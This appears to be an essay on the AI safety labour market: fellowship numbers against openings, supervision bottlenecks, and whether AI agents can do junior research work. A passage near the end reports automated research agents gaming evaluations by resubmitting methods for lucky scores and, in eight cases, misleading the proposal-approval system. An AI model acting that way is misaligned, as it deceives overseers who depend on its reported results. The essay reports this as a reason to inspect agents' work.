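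Suppose the field grows by 30% in a year and replaces the 10% of its researchers who leave. The higher estimate of 3,000 researchers would then mean 1,200 openings, enough for about half of the year's fellows if nobody else took any. The lower estimate of 600 would mean 240 openings, enough for about one in ten.

Job adverts give a rough check on demand. In September 2025, Barnes mentioned more than 300 AI safety roles on the 80,000 Hours job board. If an advert typically stays up for three months, the board would list about 1,200 roles a year, but these include policy, operations and other work as well as research.

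Few of the advertised jobs are clearly meant for newcomers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open roles from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About four (6%) were open to early-career people, meaning the title contained a word such as "junior", "intern" or "fellow", or the description asked for at most two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles.

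That leaves about 33 roles with no clear sign either way, so the share open to newcomers could be anywhere from 6% to 54%. Only 11 of the 69 adverts stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The adverts also came from only eight organisations, a small part of the field. But unadvertised jobs may be even more senior than the advertised ones. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* notes a similar lack of entry-level posts, and suggests that employers often don't advertise jobs that require decades of experience.

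The surplus of fellows is probably smaller than these figures imply. Some fellows return to a doctorate or a job they already have, and about one in nine of the alumni in Clay's LinkedIn sample went on to another fellowship. Employers such as Anthropic can also hire a fellow without advertising a post. Earlier cohorts had high placement rates, but they were much smaller, so those rates are weak evidence that current fellows will find jobs. If the number of fellows has grown faster than the number of jobs, the share of 2026 fellows employed a year after finishing should be lower than it was for 2023 or 2024 fellows. Programmes could check this by using the same definition of employment and the same one-year delay for each cohort.

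### Who would have got the job instead?

The best available evidence on displacement comes from Kairos and Constellation, which draw on their own hiring and other organisations' accounts. They report that adverts for research roles attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other work, such as running programmes, often attract hundreds of applications but at most five from people who meet the basic requirements.

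An employer with 30 qualified applicants for a research post loses very little if it can't hire its first choice. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and the employer's judgement has a correlation of 0.5 with it. On average, the first choice is then only about 0.21 standard deviations better than the second, and the second would be the better researcher about 43% of the time. With three applicants, the gap doubles to 0.42, and with only one, the post stays empty if the employer can't hire that person.

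A fellow who wins a popular research job may therefore add little to the field. However, Kairos and Constellation had a reason to stress the shortage of people for non-research work, because they were recruiting for a programme to train them. Also, "qualified" may only mean meeting the stated requirements for a post. The employers MATS interviewed wanted researchers who could work unsupervised, and perhaps only one or two of dozens of qualified applicants could do that.

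The interviews also suggest why more graduates might not lead to more researchers. The number of juniors at work is roughly the smallest of three quantities:

- the juniors who are good enough to hire
- the posts that funders will pay for
- the juniors whom senior staff can supervise

Suppose 1,000 people are good enough to hire as junior researchers, employers have money for 600, and 200 senior researchers can each supervise two. Employers can then hire only 400. Training another 100 graduates doesn't change that number, though the average quality of those hired may improve, while finding ten more supervisors raises it to 420. In this situation, a fellowship can add researchers if its graduates need less supervision than the people they replace.

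Fellowships also need supervisors. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. At that ratio, 2,000 fellows a year would need almost 1,700 mentors, or about 560 if each mentor took part in three rounds a year. Programmes like SPAR need fewer mentors per participant, but many of those mentors are the scarce senior researchers whom employers want to supervise their staff.

### The case for training more juniors anyway

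Future supervisors will mostly come from today's juniors. If each senior supervises two juniors, and one junior in four can supervise others after three years, the number of supervisors grows by half in that time, or about 14% a year. That rate would be good for a field with decades ahead of it, but slow if powerful AI arrives within a few years.

Some people could relieve the shortage sooner by managing research than by doing it. Żurek argues that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. If a manager takes on half of the supervision, a senior researcher who could supervise two juniors can supervise four. A fellow who turns out to be an average researcher but good with people might contribute more as a manager than by competing for a research post.

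Alumni can also create jobs by founding organisations, as some did with Apollo Research. Żurek guesses that the number of AI safety organisations founded each year is in the low tens, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few have much impact. If 20 start in a year and each hires five people, they create 100 jobs, which is useful but far short of 2,000. New organisations also need experienced supervisors, and may hire them away from existing ones.

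Money may be easier to find than people who can use it well. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. They give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year but leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time to assess them. More young researchers would propose more projects, but these would also add to the grantmakers' backlog. An experienced person who can assess grants or run an organisation would do more to get the money spent.

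People in the field disagree about whether it needs more researchers. Kairos and Constellation think that extra researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10%, because good ideas already exist and need people to carry them out in companies and governments. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) says that alignment research at Anthropic has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. Both could be right if the field is short of people who can take a direction and work on it without much help, which an ordinary fellowship graduate usually can't do yet.

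The training doesn't match the gaps very well. Kairos and Constellation counted roughly 20 fellowships for research and about seven for non-research work, which take around 300 fellows a year. Barnes's respondents had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. Żurek adds information security, which nearly half of the AI companies' posts on the 80,000 Hours board required.

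Some organisations have begun to fill these gaps. The Generator Residency, run by Kairos and Constellation, took its first group in summer 2026. By November, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), it had led to two more programmes, including a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Anthropic has also started a residency for established technical leaders. These programmes may do more to ease the shortage of senior people than another fellowship for recent graduates would, but they won't produce many new alignment researchers directly.

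### If AI does the junior work

The employers MATS interviewed expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They expected to look more for research taste, strategic judgement and skill in directing AI systems. They already found senior engineers better than juniors at catching bad code written by AI, as in the wider software industry.

Employers' forecasts could easily be wrong, and MATS hadn't systematically checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had been. Since the interviews, though, several experiments have shown AI agents doing much of the work that fellows do.

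Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

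(new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once without noticeably harming its general abilities. For all ten faults, their leading methods also improved results on another test that the agents never saw.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one researcher working the full eight hours cost $1,200.

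The comparison favoured the agents in two ways. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is most of what a researcher does. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If luck typically moved a score by three points, the highest of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Even so, the agents produced a good method at a low price, which is what an employer needs.

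The agents did equally well with or without a human's idea to start from. This is bad news for juniors who would mainly suggest and run variations on known methods. In a related experiment, Wen and colleagues' agents outperformed human researchers at the harder problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

People still had to choose the ten faults and build reliable tests for them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that researchers can hand over any task with a score that is easy to check, but must still decide which scores are worth improving. Chen did this work as an Anthropic fellow, and the job was to design a research system for agents to work in, which takes more judgement than running the experiments by hand.

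### Can AI supply research taste as well?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge alignment proposals. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test set was the 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and one proposal had clearly scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

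With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. It scored 69% on pairs that addressed different questions. The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only about 53% of the time. Employers say they want research taste, but experienced researchers hardly agree on which proposals show it until they have discussed them.

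Models do better when someone has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power to match the best human expert's result, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The computing power estimate is imprecise, ranging from slightly better than the experts to more than four times as efficient, and the tasks came from general AI research rather than alignment specifically. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly found that in political science, the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

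Choosing questions therefore seems the safest skill for a new researcher to develop, but it is also the hardest to teach in a short programme. People have usually learned it by carrying out other people's ideas for several years and seeing which ones fail. If employers give that work to agents, each employer saves money, but the field loses the jobs in which junior researchers used to become senior ones. An employer has little reason to pay to train someone who may take the skill to a competitor. Donors could pay for the training instead, through longer fellowships.

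Someone also has to check what the agents do. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 automated attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by luck, but in eight it misled the system that approved proposals. Arcadia Impact, which has studied several automated alignment projects, argues that researchers need better tools for inspecting them and judging whether the results are useful. Checking agents' work could become an entry-level job, but the employers MATS interviewed thought juniors were worse than seniors at catching an AI's mistakes.

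A fellowship could give people practice at both. Fellows might audit an agent's finished project in which the mentor has already found the errors. Or they might score a set of proposals, argue about them with experienced researchers and score them again. In Baig and colleagues' study, agreement rose from 53% to 68% when only confident judgements made after discussion were counted. Some of that rise came from leaving out the unsure judgements, and people can talk each other into a mistake. But a fellow could judge dozens of proposals this way in the time it takes to finish one project, and later compare those judgements with how the research turned out.
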